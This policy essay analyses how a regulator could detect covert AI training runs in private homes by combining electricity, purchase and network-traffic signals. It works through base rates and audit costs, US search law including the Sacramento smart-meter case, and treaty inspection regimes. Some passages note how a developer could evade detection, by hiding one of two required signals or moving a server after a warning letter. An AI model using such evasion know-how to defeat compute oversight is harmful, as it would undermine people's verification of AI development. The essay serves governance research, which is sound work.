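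A false link combines evidence about different people. Suppose a reseller's invoice gives the street address of a building with 50 flats but no flat number. The probability that at least one of the flats has an innocent power step is:

1 − 0.998^50 ≈ 9.5%

That is almost 50 times the rate for a single household. A program that treats the building as one address would regularly match one resident's order with the electricity used by another resident's heat pump.

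*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) measures the effect of poor linking in corporate cybersecurity. It tests software that combines weak warning signs about a company's staff and computers. Without an inventory showing who uses which device, the software treated a person's device and account as two separate entities, each with half the evidence, and false positives rose by 64%.

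The same paper supports combining faint signals, provided the program weights them well. Giving less weight to signals that appear often reduced false positives from 290 a day to 30 while finding the same share of attacks. When three faint anomalies concerned the same entity, the weighted method detected 70% of cases, but only 37% when limited to ten false positives a day. These results come mainly from the paper's own test environments. On one outside dataset, LANL, combining signals led to a single detection.

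The paper also reports a test that spread suspicion along the links between accounts and devices. This raised alerts on everyone an attack affected, and false positives increased from 11 to 19 a day. A regulator who followed shared addresses and bank accounts could expect a similar result.

Linking records is easier for cloud companies, which already keep each customer's name, billing address, card details and network addresses. Seferis and Fist suggest that cloud companies' reports use customer identifiers instead of legal names, to protect privacy. For houses, an electricity company, an internet provider and a reseller would first have to agree on an identifier. Scrambled addresses match only if the companies wrote the original address the same way, so a home recorded as "Flat 2, 14 Mill Road" by one company and "14B Mill Rd" by another would look like two places.

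The order of the searches also affects how many households' records are searched. In the example, a regulator who starts with purchases has about 506 households to look up, and the electricity company needs to hand over only their records. If the regulator starts with power steps, it has to ask resellers about 2,009 households, after the company has searched the readings of all 1,000,000.

### What timing adds

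If someone buys a server for a covert run, the power step should follow soon after delivery. This order could be useful evidence, though no published study seems to have tested it. Suppose the records cover two years, and the step comes within 60 days of the purchase in 80% of covert households with both signals. If an innocent household bought hardware and installed a heat pump at unrelated times, the chance of the same pattern would be about 60 ÷ 730, or 8%, giving a likelihood ratio of about 10.

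Requiring the right timing helps when the signals are independent, but the probability is already high in that case. The requirement leaves 4.3 covert households and 0.08 innocent ones, which raises the probability from 84% to 98%. With the more realistic overlap, of the 250 innocent households with both signals, 249 have them because they bought the hardware to use it, and they plug it in as promptly as a covert developer does. If 80% of those 249 also show a step in electricity use within 60 days, about 199 remain, and the probability stays at 2%.

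Timing helps more against false links. In the building with 50 flats, the probability that an unrelated power step occurs within 60 days after the order is below 1%, compared with 9.5% for a step at any time. A power step that began months before the first delivery needs another explanation.

How long the extra consumption lasts might distinguish covert training from other uses of the same hardware. A training run ends after, say, 90 days, while a miner or a host who rents out machines wants to keep them busy for years. If the extra consumption ended within six months in 70% of covert households and 10% of innocent ones, the likelihood ratio would be 7, and the probability of covert training given the power and purchase signals would rise from 2% to 13%. But the regulator would get this evidence only after the run had finished, and a developer could keep consumption high by starting a second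 run or renting the machines out.

Several addresses together might reveal more than a single address would. If ten linked buyers all show a power step in the same week, they are unlikely to have acted independently. But a company that installs compute nodes in a new housing development would produce the same pattern.

### How the answer moves with the base rate

As with the leaking pipes, the result depends on how common covert training is. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) shows how large this effect can be with a detector that wrongly flags 5% of human-written essays. About 16% of its flags are correct if 1 essay in 100 is AI-generated, and 95% are correct if AI essays are far more common (half of the total, on these figures).

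Ten covert households per million is a generous assumption. Across 143 million American homes, that rate would mean 1,430 covert homes, enough for about 36 hidden runs of 10^24 FLOP at forty homes each. A single such run would involve only 0.28 households per million.

| Covert households per million | Power and purchases, if independent | Power and purchases, with 50% overlap | Purchases and traffic | All three |
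|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 13% | 0.06% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 35% | 0.2% | 2% | 3% |
| 10 | 84% | 2% | 15% | 24% |
| 100 | 98% | 18% | 64% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 68% | 95% | 97% |

If there is one hidden run in the country, an address with all three signals still has less than a 1% probability of hosting it. The rows with high base rates are relevant when a regulator already has other information. If an informant reliably reports that one household in a town of 10,000 is training covertly, the base rate there is 100 per million, and an address in that town with all three signals has about a 76% probability of being the site. The informant's report raises the probability far more than better detectors are likely to.

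### Published attempts to combine indicators

The closest thing to a quantitative model of hidden AI projects comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to put all their AI chips in data centres that each side can inspect. A reader's comment under AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a post about further research, quotes the group's estimate that if China began diverting chips a year in advance, it could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power out of the agreement (with 80% confidence) without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation".

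Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the project, simplifies this to 98.5% of existing chips traced and 1.5% possibly hidden. The 1.5% is slightly above the top of the quoted range, so it is better read as a pessimistic case than as the central estimate. It would be about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count.

The model assumes that a government is cheating and estimates how much it could hide. Unlike the household example, it doesn't address the probability that a particular flagged address is training an AI model. It can't supply a base rate either, because it doesn't estimate how many people cheat. The AI Futures Project itself reports "substantial uncertainty" and says its team members had different intuitions about covert projects. It lists better modelling of these projects as a priority.

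Other work on verification recommends using several methods but doesn't calculate how strong their combined evidence would be. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposed satellite images, energy monitoring and customs data as ways to find undeclared data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists more methods and rates the feasibility of each, but gives no error rates for power-grid analysis or the other ways of detecting hidden sites. It warns that some methods for finding underground sites may not distinguish a data centre from other construction. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that no single method would reliably find a data centre on the seabed, but that a layered approach "raises the bar substantially". The methods it considers most promising are monitoring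 the few companies that make suitable pressure vessels and tracking the ships that lay power cables.

Layering in this sense means investigating a site if any one method flags it, whereas the household example required two or more signals at once. Acting on any one signal finds more covert sites but also flags more innocent ones. In the household example, a regulator who investigated every household with either a power step or a purchase cluster would find 9.6 of the 10 covert ones, more than with either signal alone. But the regulator would also have to investigate 2,250 innocent households, and each flagged household would have only a 0.4% chance of being covert. So even if several methods together make evasion difficult, that doesn't show how far to trust an alarm.

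Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a site that looks ordinary in satellite images may still draw unusual amounts of power, and that combining satellites with power monitoring also narrows the list of candidates because the two channels are independent. The first point is sound, but they assert the independence without measuring it, and it is doubtful for innocent sites. A cold store's constant refrigeration, for example, explains both the large chillers on its roof and the flat load on its meter. Both methods also work less well on smaller sites, so a small covert site is likely to escape both. Koopmanschap and Barten list combined detection methods among the subjects for future research.

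*AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum post, borrows from anti-money-laundering (AML) work and proposes combining scattered records that together could reveal rogue data centres and hidden training runs. The post mentions a tool, built by the author's acquaintances in Ukraine, that searches the government's procurement website to estimate how much computing power the country has. This could help track purchases by public bodies, but private buyers don't publish tenders. Like Cankaya's essay, the post gives no hit rates or false-alarm rates.

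### Rates that nobody has measured

No public study seems to have measured any of the rates in the household example. The table lists each assumption beside the closest available figure.

| Rate | Assumed | Closest available figure |
|---|---|---|
| Covert households with a power step | 90% | None from homes, though measured server loads suggest a step of about 8 kW |
| Innocent households with a power step | 0.2% | None for a detector that has to rule out heat pumps, growers and miners |
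| Covert households with a purchase cluster | 60% | Epoch AI's assumption that about 25% of smuggled computing power comes to light |
| Innocent households with a purchase cluster | 0.05% | None, because no country publishes a list of orders |
| Innocent bulk buyers with a power step | 50% | None |
| Covert households with the traffic pattern | 30% | Tests on laboratory networks |
| Innocent households with the traffic pattern | 2% | The 0.23% of cable subscribers who use more than 5 TB a month, which measures only volume |

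The smuggling figures don't help much in estimating the hit rate of a purchase detector. Epoch AI counts about 300,000 H100-equivalents in publicly alleged cases, which is 45% of its estimate of the total. However, nobody has observed the total, and even a correct ratio would not be the detector's hit rate.

Laboratory error rates don't apply to households either. Kimpson set the alarm threshold for his current-based detector so that 5% of the five-second recordings in a calibration set of declared work would exceed it. He chose that rate, and it applies to one chip doing known tasks.

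The overlap between purchases and power steps would be the easiest of these rates to measure. A researcher would need only a few hundred bulk buyers who agreed to an inspection and shared their meter readings. If 300 innocent buyers took part and none had a power step, the researcher could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of innocent buyers have one. With the example's other rates, an address with both signals would then be covert with a probability of at least 52%. If about 150 of the 300 had a power step, that probability would be close to 2%.

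## When combined signals would justify an audit

In the household example, an address with a bulk purchase and a power step had a 2% probability of hosting covert training, and one with a bulk purchase and suspicious traffic had 15%. An audit would mean demanding records from the occupant or sending inspectors. Whether it is justified depends on the probability of covert training, the value of discovering it, and the burden the audit would place on the regulator and on people who turn out to be innocent.

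### Weighing a discovery against its cost

The regulator should audit when:

P × B > C

An audit is worthwhile if P > C ÷ B, where P is the probability of a violation, C is the cost of the audit plus the burden on an innocent occupant, and B is the benefit of finding the violation.

If an audit always finds the violation, the average number of audits per discovery is 1 ÷ P:

Power and purchases: (5.4 + 250) ÷ 5.4 ≈ 47 audits

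Purchases and traffic: (1.8 + 10) ÷ 1.8 ≈ 7 audits

Suppose a home inspection costs $20,000, half for the officials' time and half to account for the disruption to the household. Each discovery would then cost about $950,000 with the first pair of signals and $130,000 with the second.

B is harder to estimate. One house with one server does a fortieth of a 10^24 FLOP run, so finding it achieves little unless it leads inspectors to the other 39. It often might lead to them, because the server has to exchange updates with the others and may store their addresses. Delay also reduces B. The developer has done two-thirds of the computation 60 days into a 90-day run, and after 90 days inspectors may find only a finished model that someone has already copied elsewhere.

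People who fear a catastrophe from AI may set B so high that the formula justifies almost anything. If they knew that one run was hidden in American homes and valued stopping it at $10 trillion, the formula would justify inspecting all 143 million homes, which would cost $2.9 trillion at $20,000 each. Most legal systems prevent this by requiring some evidence against a particular home, however large the benefit.

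### From a letter to an inspection

A regulator can start with cheaper checks, which are worthwhile at a lower probability.

| Step | What it could confirm | What it could rule out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question to the buyer | Little, unless the buyer admits training or gives an answer that proves false | Covert training, if an outsider such as a university or mining pool supports the answer | Warns the buyer |
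| Demand for records | The size of a run, if the computer logs are genuine | Covert training, if contracts and logs account for the chips' time | The buyer can forge or omit records |
| Temporary fast meter | A power rhythm typical of training | A server running at that address while the meter is there | The owner can pause the run, and power does not reveal total FLOP |
| Inspection | The number and type of chips, and perhaps the software and data | A large cluster at that address | The owner can move hardware or encrypt disks |

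An inspection can be simple. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), nuclear inspectors rely heavily on looking, counting and using tape measures. An AI inspector could likewise count accelerators and compare their serial numbers with a seller's invoice. Finding out what the chips had computed would take longer.

We can illustrate what these steps could achieve by assuming that each of the first three clears 80% of the remaining innocent households and wrongly clears 10% of the remaining covert ones.

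| Stage | Covert households left | Innocent households left | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and purchases | 5.4 | 250 | 2% |
| After the question | 4.9 | 50 | 9% |
| After the records | 4.4 | 10 | 30% |
| After the meter | 3.9 | 2 | 66% |

The regulator would inspect about six homes instead of 255 and find 3.9 covert households instead of 5.4. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because both checks can give the wrong result for the same household. A developer who can invent a convincing business for the letter can probably forge the records too, and an innocent hobbyist who keeps no paperwork may fail both checks.

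Allowing 30 days to answer a letter and another 30 to produce records would use up most of a 90-day training run. The developer might also move the server as soon as the letter arrived, although a sudden drop in electricity use would then be a reason to look more closely.

### What an American judge would require

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and American courts use two main levels of suspicion to apply it. Police can stop someone briefly if they have reasonable suspicion, meaning they can point to specific facts that suggest a crime. A search warrant requires probable cause, which the Supreme Court described in Illinois v. Gates (1983) as a "fair probability" that a search will find evidence in a particular place.

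The Court has refused to turn these standards into percentages. When the law professor C. M. A. McCauliff surveyed federal judges in 1982, their answers averaged roughly 30% for reasonable suspicion and 45% for probable cause. By that guide, no realistic combination in the household example would support a search warrant, since even all three signals together give a probability of only 24%. The probability would be 84%, enough for a warrant, if the signals were independent, but nobody has shown that they are.

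Gates is also the leading case on weak tips. An anonymous letter told Illinois police that a married couple sold drugs. It predicted that the wife would drive to Florida and the husband would fly there and drive the car back with drugs in the boot. Police watched the husband fly to Florida, stay in a room registered to his wife and start driving north with her the next morning. Each act was innocent by itself, but the Court found probable cause because the letter had predicted details that a stranger was unlikely to know.

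In Florida v. J.L. (2000), an anonymous caller said that a young man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop had a gun. Police found a man who matched the description, but the Court held that the tip did not establish even reasonable suspicion, because anyone at the bus stop could have described him. A jump in electricity use at the home of someone who has bought accelerators is similarly weak evidence, since most people who buy such hardware plug it in. The same meter readings would be much stronger evidence if an informant had predicted the week in which ten seemingly unrelated houses would switch on servers.

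These standards could stop the regulator halfway through the four steps. A question and a demand for records might raise the probability to 30%, but fitting a fast meter to a home would probably count as a search and need probable cause. An unanswered letter might be statistical evidence, but the Supreme Court has said that a refusal to cooperate does not by itself justify a detention or seizure.

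### Inspections without an individual suspect

American officials can sometimes inspect a building without evidence against its owner. In Camara v. Municipal Court (1967), a San Francisco tenant refused to let a housing inspector in. The Supreme Court required a warrant but said a judge could issue one under reasonable standards for a whole area, such as the age and condition of its buildings. Marshall v. Barlow's (1978) applied similar reasoning to workplace safety inspections. Inspectors needed a warrant if the owner refused entry, but they could get one by showing they had chosen the business under a neutral general plan.

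A compute regulator might therefore get a warrant to inspect every tenth registered site with more than 16 H100s. Extending this to private homes would be harder. The Court accepted housing inspections partly because they were not aimed at finding evidence of crime and because the public had long accepted them. If the main purpose becomes a criminal investigation, officials need an ordinary search warrant.

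Los Angeles v. Patel (2015) is the closest precedent for demanding records. The city required hotels to show their guest registers to police on request. The Supreme Court struck the rule down because hotel owners had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before being penalized for refusing it. A regulator could meet that requirement with administrative subpoenas, which are written demands for records that the recipient can challenge in court.

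An exception lets officials inspect closely regulated industries without a warrant under some conditions. In Patel, the Court said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. Congress could try to make licensed data centres a fifth. This would help the regulator check companies that had applied for a licence, but not someone who trained secretly in a house.

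### Records that other companies hold

The regulator could also request data from a buyer's bank, internet provider or electricity company. For decades, the Constitution rarely prevented such requests, because under the third-party doctrine people generally lost Fourth Amendment protection for information they shared with a company. The leading cases concerned bank records and dialled telephone numbers. Carpenter v. United States (2018) made an exception for mobile-phone location records, which can reveal almost everywhere a person has been.

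The U.S. Supreme Court widened that exception in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a bank robbery in Virginia, police obtained a warrant that required Google to produce anonymous location data for phones within 150 metres of the bank. They narrowed the list in two further steps and ended with three names. The Court ruled that this was a search, even though the data covered only a short period and Google held it. It left a lower court to decide whether every step had probable cause and was described specifically enough.

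This question also matters for an audit that narrows thousands of addresses to a few. If courts decide that one warrant cannot cover the later steps, a regulator may have to return to court at each stage.

Of the three signals, purchase records have the least constitutional protection, because they resemble the bank records that Chatrie distinguishes from location data. The protection for network flow records is less certain. They show whom a subscriber contacted, much as dialled numbers do, but they can also reveal when people are at home. For many such records, a federal statute already requires police to get a court order based on specific facts that make the records relevant to a criminal investigation.

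European Union law also limits what governments can make companies store. In La Quadrature du Net (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that member states may not require providers to keep everyone's traffic and location data just to fight crime. They may require it temporarily during a serious threat to national security, and may order targeted retention for serious crime. An American regulator would mainly struggle to get access to flow records, while a European one might find that the provider was never allowed to keep them in bulk for this purpose.

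### Electricity use inside the home

American courts have considered electricity use and heat as evidence mainly in cannabis cases. In Kyllo v. United States (2001), federal agents pointed a thermal camera at a house in Oregon and saw unusual heat from the garage roof and a wall. They used the image, utility bills and informants' tips to get a warrant, and found more than 100 plants. The Supreme Court held that using the camera was itself a search, because it revealed details of the home that the agents could otherwise have learned only by going inside.

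A federal appeals court extended this reasoning to smart meters in Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville (2018). The Illinois city's public utility took readings every 15 minutes. The court held that collecting this data was a search because it could reveal what people did at home. It found the search reasonable because the city used the data to run the grid rather than to prosecute anyone, but warned that its conclusion might change if the city took readings more often or gave police easy access to them. A regulator who wanted two readings a second to look for training would raise both concerns.

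### Sacramento's lists of heavy users

Sacramento has already tried something close to a household search for power steps. From about 2014, its police looked for illegal cannabis growers by asking the local public utility, SMUD, for lists of customers who used a lot of electricity. According to the City of Sacramento's *Opposition to Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025), police later sent requests about every three months, one postal area at a time. They asked which homes used at least 2,800 kWh a month and had a 12-hour or 18-hour pattern typical of grow lamps.

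The city generally sent a warning letter to customers who used between 2,800 and 8,000 kWh, giving them 30 days to correct any violation. If they did not reply, the city usually asked SMUD for newer data and investigated further if the pattern continued. For customers above 8,000 kWh, police generally skipped the letter and looked for enough evidence to get a warrant.

A home with one eight-chip H100 server would fall into the letter group:

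863 kWh + 7.9 kW × 730 hours ≈ 6,600 kWh a month

The city's second filter would have excluded it, because a server runs 24 hours a day rather than 12 or 18. Without that filter, the list would have included many more innocent homes. Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025) reports that police had lowered the threshold from 7,000 kWh in 2014. SMUD's analysts acknowledged that air conditioning, heat pumps or a large house could explain such use, and one said they had used 3,500 kWh the previous month.

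SMUD gave police more than 33,000 tips over the years and had about 650,000 customers, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued to stop the programme. If every tip concerned a different household, that would be one customer in 20. Nobody seems to have published the share of tips that were wrong. According to an expert report cited in the city's brief, nearly 97% of the city's investigations into illegal growing began with SMUD's data, but this figure doesn't measure how many of the households on the lists were growing cannabis.

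In EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al*, Alfonso Nguyen, who uses a wheelchair and says he was innocent, describes two visits from county sheriff's deputies. On the first, he says, a deputy pushed his wheelchair aside and searched the house without a warrant. On the second, deputies accused him of growing cannabis because of his electricity use, and one put a hand over his gun. AsAmNews' *Judge rules police can't use electricity data to hunt pot grows* (2025) attributes the high consumption to medical equipment. For visits like these, $10,000 may be far too low an estimate of the burden on an innocent household.

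Follow-up checks did not reliably correct the lists. CapRadio, a local public radio station, reviewed more than 40 search warrant applications from 2018 and 2019 and found that dozens described minimal surveillance. Some officers cited metal bars on the front windows as a sign of cannabis growing, while another treated the absence of bars as a sign that the growers were trying to blend in. A clue that counts against the occupant whether present or absent has a likelihood ratio of 1. Police also put the electricity records of neighbours who were not suspects into public court documents.

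EFF also says that more than 85% of the fines for home growing went to owners of Asian descent, and that a police official removed non-Asian names from one of SMUD's lists. Even when the same electricity threshold applies to everyone, officials can discriminate in choosing which flagged homes to pursue.

SMUD's *Opposition to Writ of Mandate* (2025) argued that the utility owned the data and had to share it when police asked, and that customers could opt out of smart meters. The court ruled against SMUD in November 2025. The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) found that SMUD had violated a state privacy law and ordered it to stop handing over customer data by postal area without an ongoing investigation. Regular requests for whole areas did not count as an ongoing investigation. The court rejected the claims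 against the city and the claim that SMUD had violated the state constitution.

EFF disagrees with the constitutional part. The city says that it received only monthly totals and that residents have no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. EFF replies that SMUD searched hourly readings on behalf of the police to decide whose totals to send. The same dispute would arise if an electricity company ran a detector for covert training and gave the regulator only a list of addresses.

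The trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, but it makes the order of the searches important. Asking a California public utility for every home with a flat 8 kW load would closely resemble what the court prohibited. A request covering 506 named bulk buyers is narrower, although the regulator might still need evidence of a particular violation. A mistake can also be expensive. In EFF's *Motion for Attorney Fees* (2026), the winning residents' lawyers asked for about $2.09 million.

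### What triggers an inspection under a treaty

Arms-control treaties deal with suspicion between governments, and they differ mainly in who can start or stop an inspection.

| Inspection | Who starts it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | Any member state | Three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council, within 12 hours |
| Nuclear safeguards, complementary access under the Additional Protocol | The staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Nobody by vote, though the country can refuse and risk a finding of non-compliance |
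| Nuclear test ban, on-site inspection (treaty not yet in force) | Any member state, with the approval of at least 30 of 51 Executive Council members | Any 22 members who withhold approval |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the 41 members of the Executive Council vote against it. Even so, no state seems to have requested one since the treaty took effect in 1997. A government that makes an accusation may have to reveal its intelligence, and it is embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing.

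Complementary access is a closer model for responding to secondary signals. The IAEA can request it to resolve a question or inconsistency in a country's declarations, usually with 24 hours' notice. The agency normally has to let the country explain first, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the access. Similarly, a country that imported 10,000 accelerators and declared 8,000 could be asked to explain the difference before anyone sent inspectors.

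Some treaties limit the number of inspections instead. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* cites New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, which allowed 18 on-site inspections a year. Under such a quota, the chance of finding a violation depends heavily on how well the signals identify suspicious sites. If each inspected site independently had a 2% probability of a violation, 18 inspections would have a 30% chance of finding at least one. At 15% per site, the chance would be 95%.

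A treaty does not necessarily give inspectors access to private buildings. The chemical-weapons treaty lets countries take account of their constitutional rules on searches. If the owner of a private site in the United States refuses a challenge inspection, the government must get a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. Under an AI treaty with the same provision, the regulator would again face the problem of the 2% and 15% probabilities.

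### Inspections in the AI proposals

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* proposes short-notice challenge inspections, modelled on those for chemical weapons. Inspectors would compare chip identifiers with declared inventories and examine activity logs. To protect trade secrets, they might see enough to check for unauthorised training but not enough to learn exactly what the chips were doing. The paper leaves open who would decide on inspections and how an agency would settle disputes.

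Its standard for suspicion is sometimes too low. It treats a sudden rise in chip imports far above the needs of declared facilities as an indication of non-compliance. Such a rise would be a good reason to ask questions, but the importer might be a reseller or a new cloud company.

The MIRI draft lists challenge inspections alongside supply-chain tracking, power monitoring and whistleblowers as ways to find chips. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to chips in monitored facilities, at least at first. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers. They suggest narrow authority, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards, and argue that letting a private company build superintelligence would concentrate power far more.

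*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) groups its verification methods into checks built into chips, checks outside the chips and checks that involve personnel. The methods include network taps, analogue sensors and whistleblower programmes. Taps and sensors can produce better evidence than an internet provider's flow records, but someone has to install them at a known site. Whistleblowers, however, can lead inspectors to an undeclared site.

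### Requiring two signals

Suppose a law allowed compulsory audits on indirect evidence only when at least two secondary signals pointed to the same address. Officials could not act on a hunch or, as in Sacramento, on one list of heavy users. The rule would be simple, and a judge could check it without knowing the base rate. In the household example, it would cut the list from about 2,260 addresses with either a power step or a purchase cluster to 255 with both. The law would have to name the signals in advance, because otherwise officials could count almost anything as a second signal, as they did with the window bars.

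Requiring any two signals ignores how the signals depend on each other. The rule treats all three pairs alike, although their probabilities in the example range from 2% to 15%. Legislators could allow different steps for different pairs. For example, power and purchases together might justify a demand for records, while an inspection would require further evidence. But the ranking of the pairs is based on assumed rates, so any list of approved pairs would be a guess until somebody measured how often the signals occur together.

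The rule can also block action when a single signal is very informative. A real-estate company that orders 400 accelerators should be asked why, even if its electricity use looks normal. Legislators could allow questions after one signal, with answers voluntary. They could also exempt an informant's first-hand account from the rule by treating it as direct evidence.

Privacy is the most serious objection. To find addresses with two signals, someone has to search the records of people who have none, and the law might encourage the government to build one database of everyone's purchases, traffic and electricity use. Checking purchases first avoids much of this, because the electricity company then looks up only the bulk buyers. An independent body could do the matching and give the regulator only the addresses that meet the rule.

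These safeguards still depend on a register of accelerator sales, and a register that included graphics cards would list mostly gamers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and call doing so "certainly not morally desirable". They worry that better algorithms will eventually make such computers powerful enough to matter, which is one reason they want to restrict AI research as well as hardware. A register limited to data-centre accelerators would intrude on fewer people but miss bulk purchases of gaming cards.

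If the rule is published, developers will also know that they need to hide only one of the two signals. In the example, 4 of the 10 covert households have no purchase cluster, so a search that starts with purchases misses them. Random audits would make evasion less predictable, but if drawn from all households, they would find almost nothing. Fifty random audits of the 506 bulk buyers would find 0.6 covert households on average and give a first estimate of how many innocent buyers have a power step.
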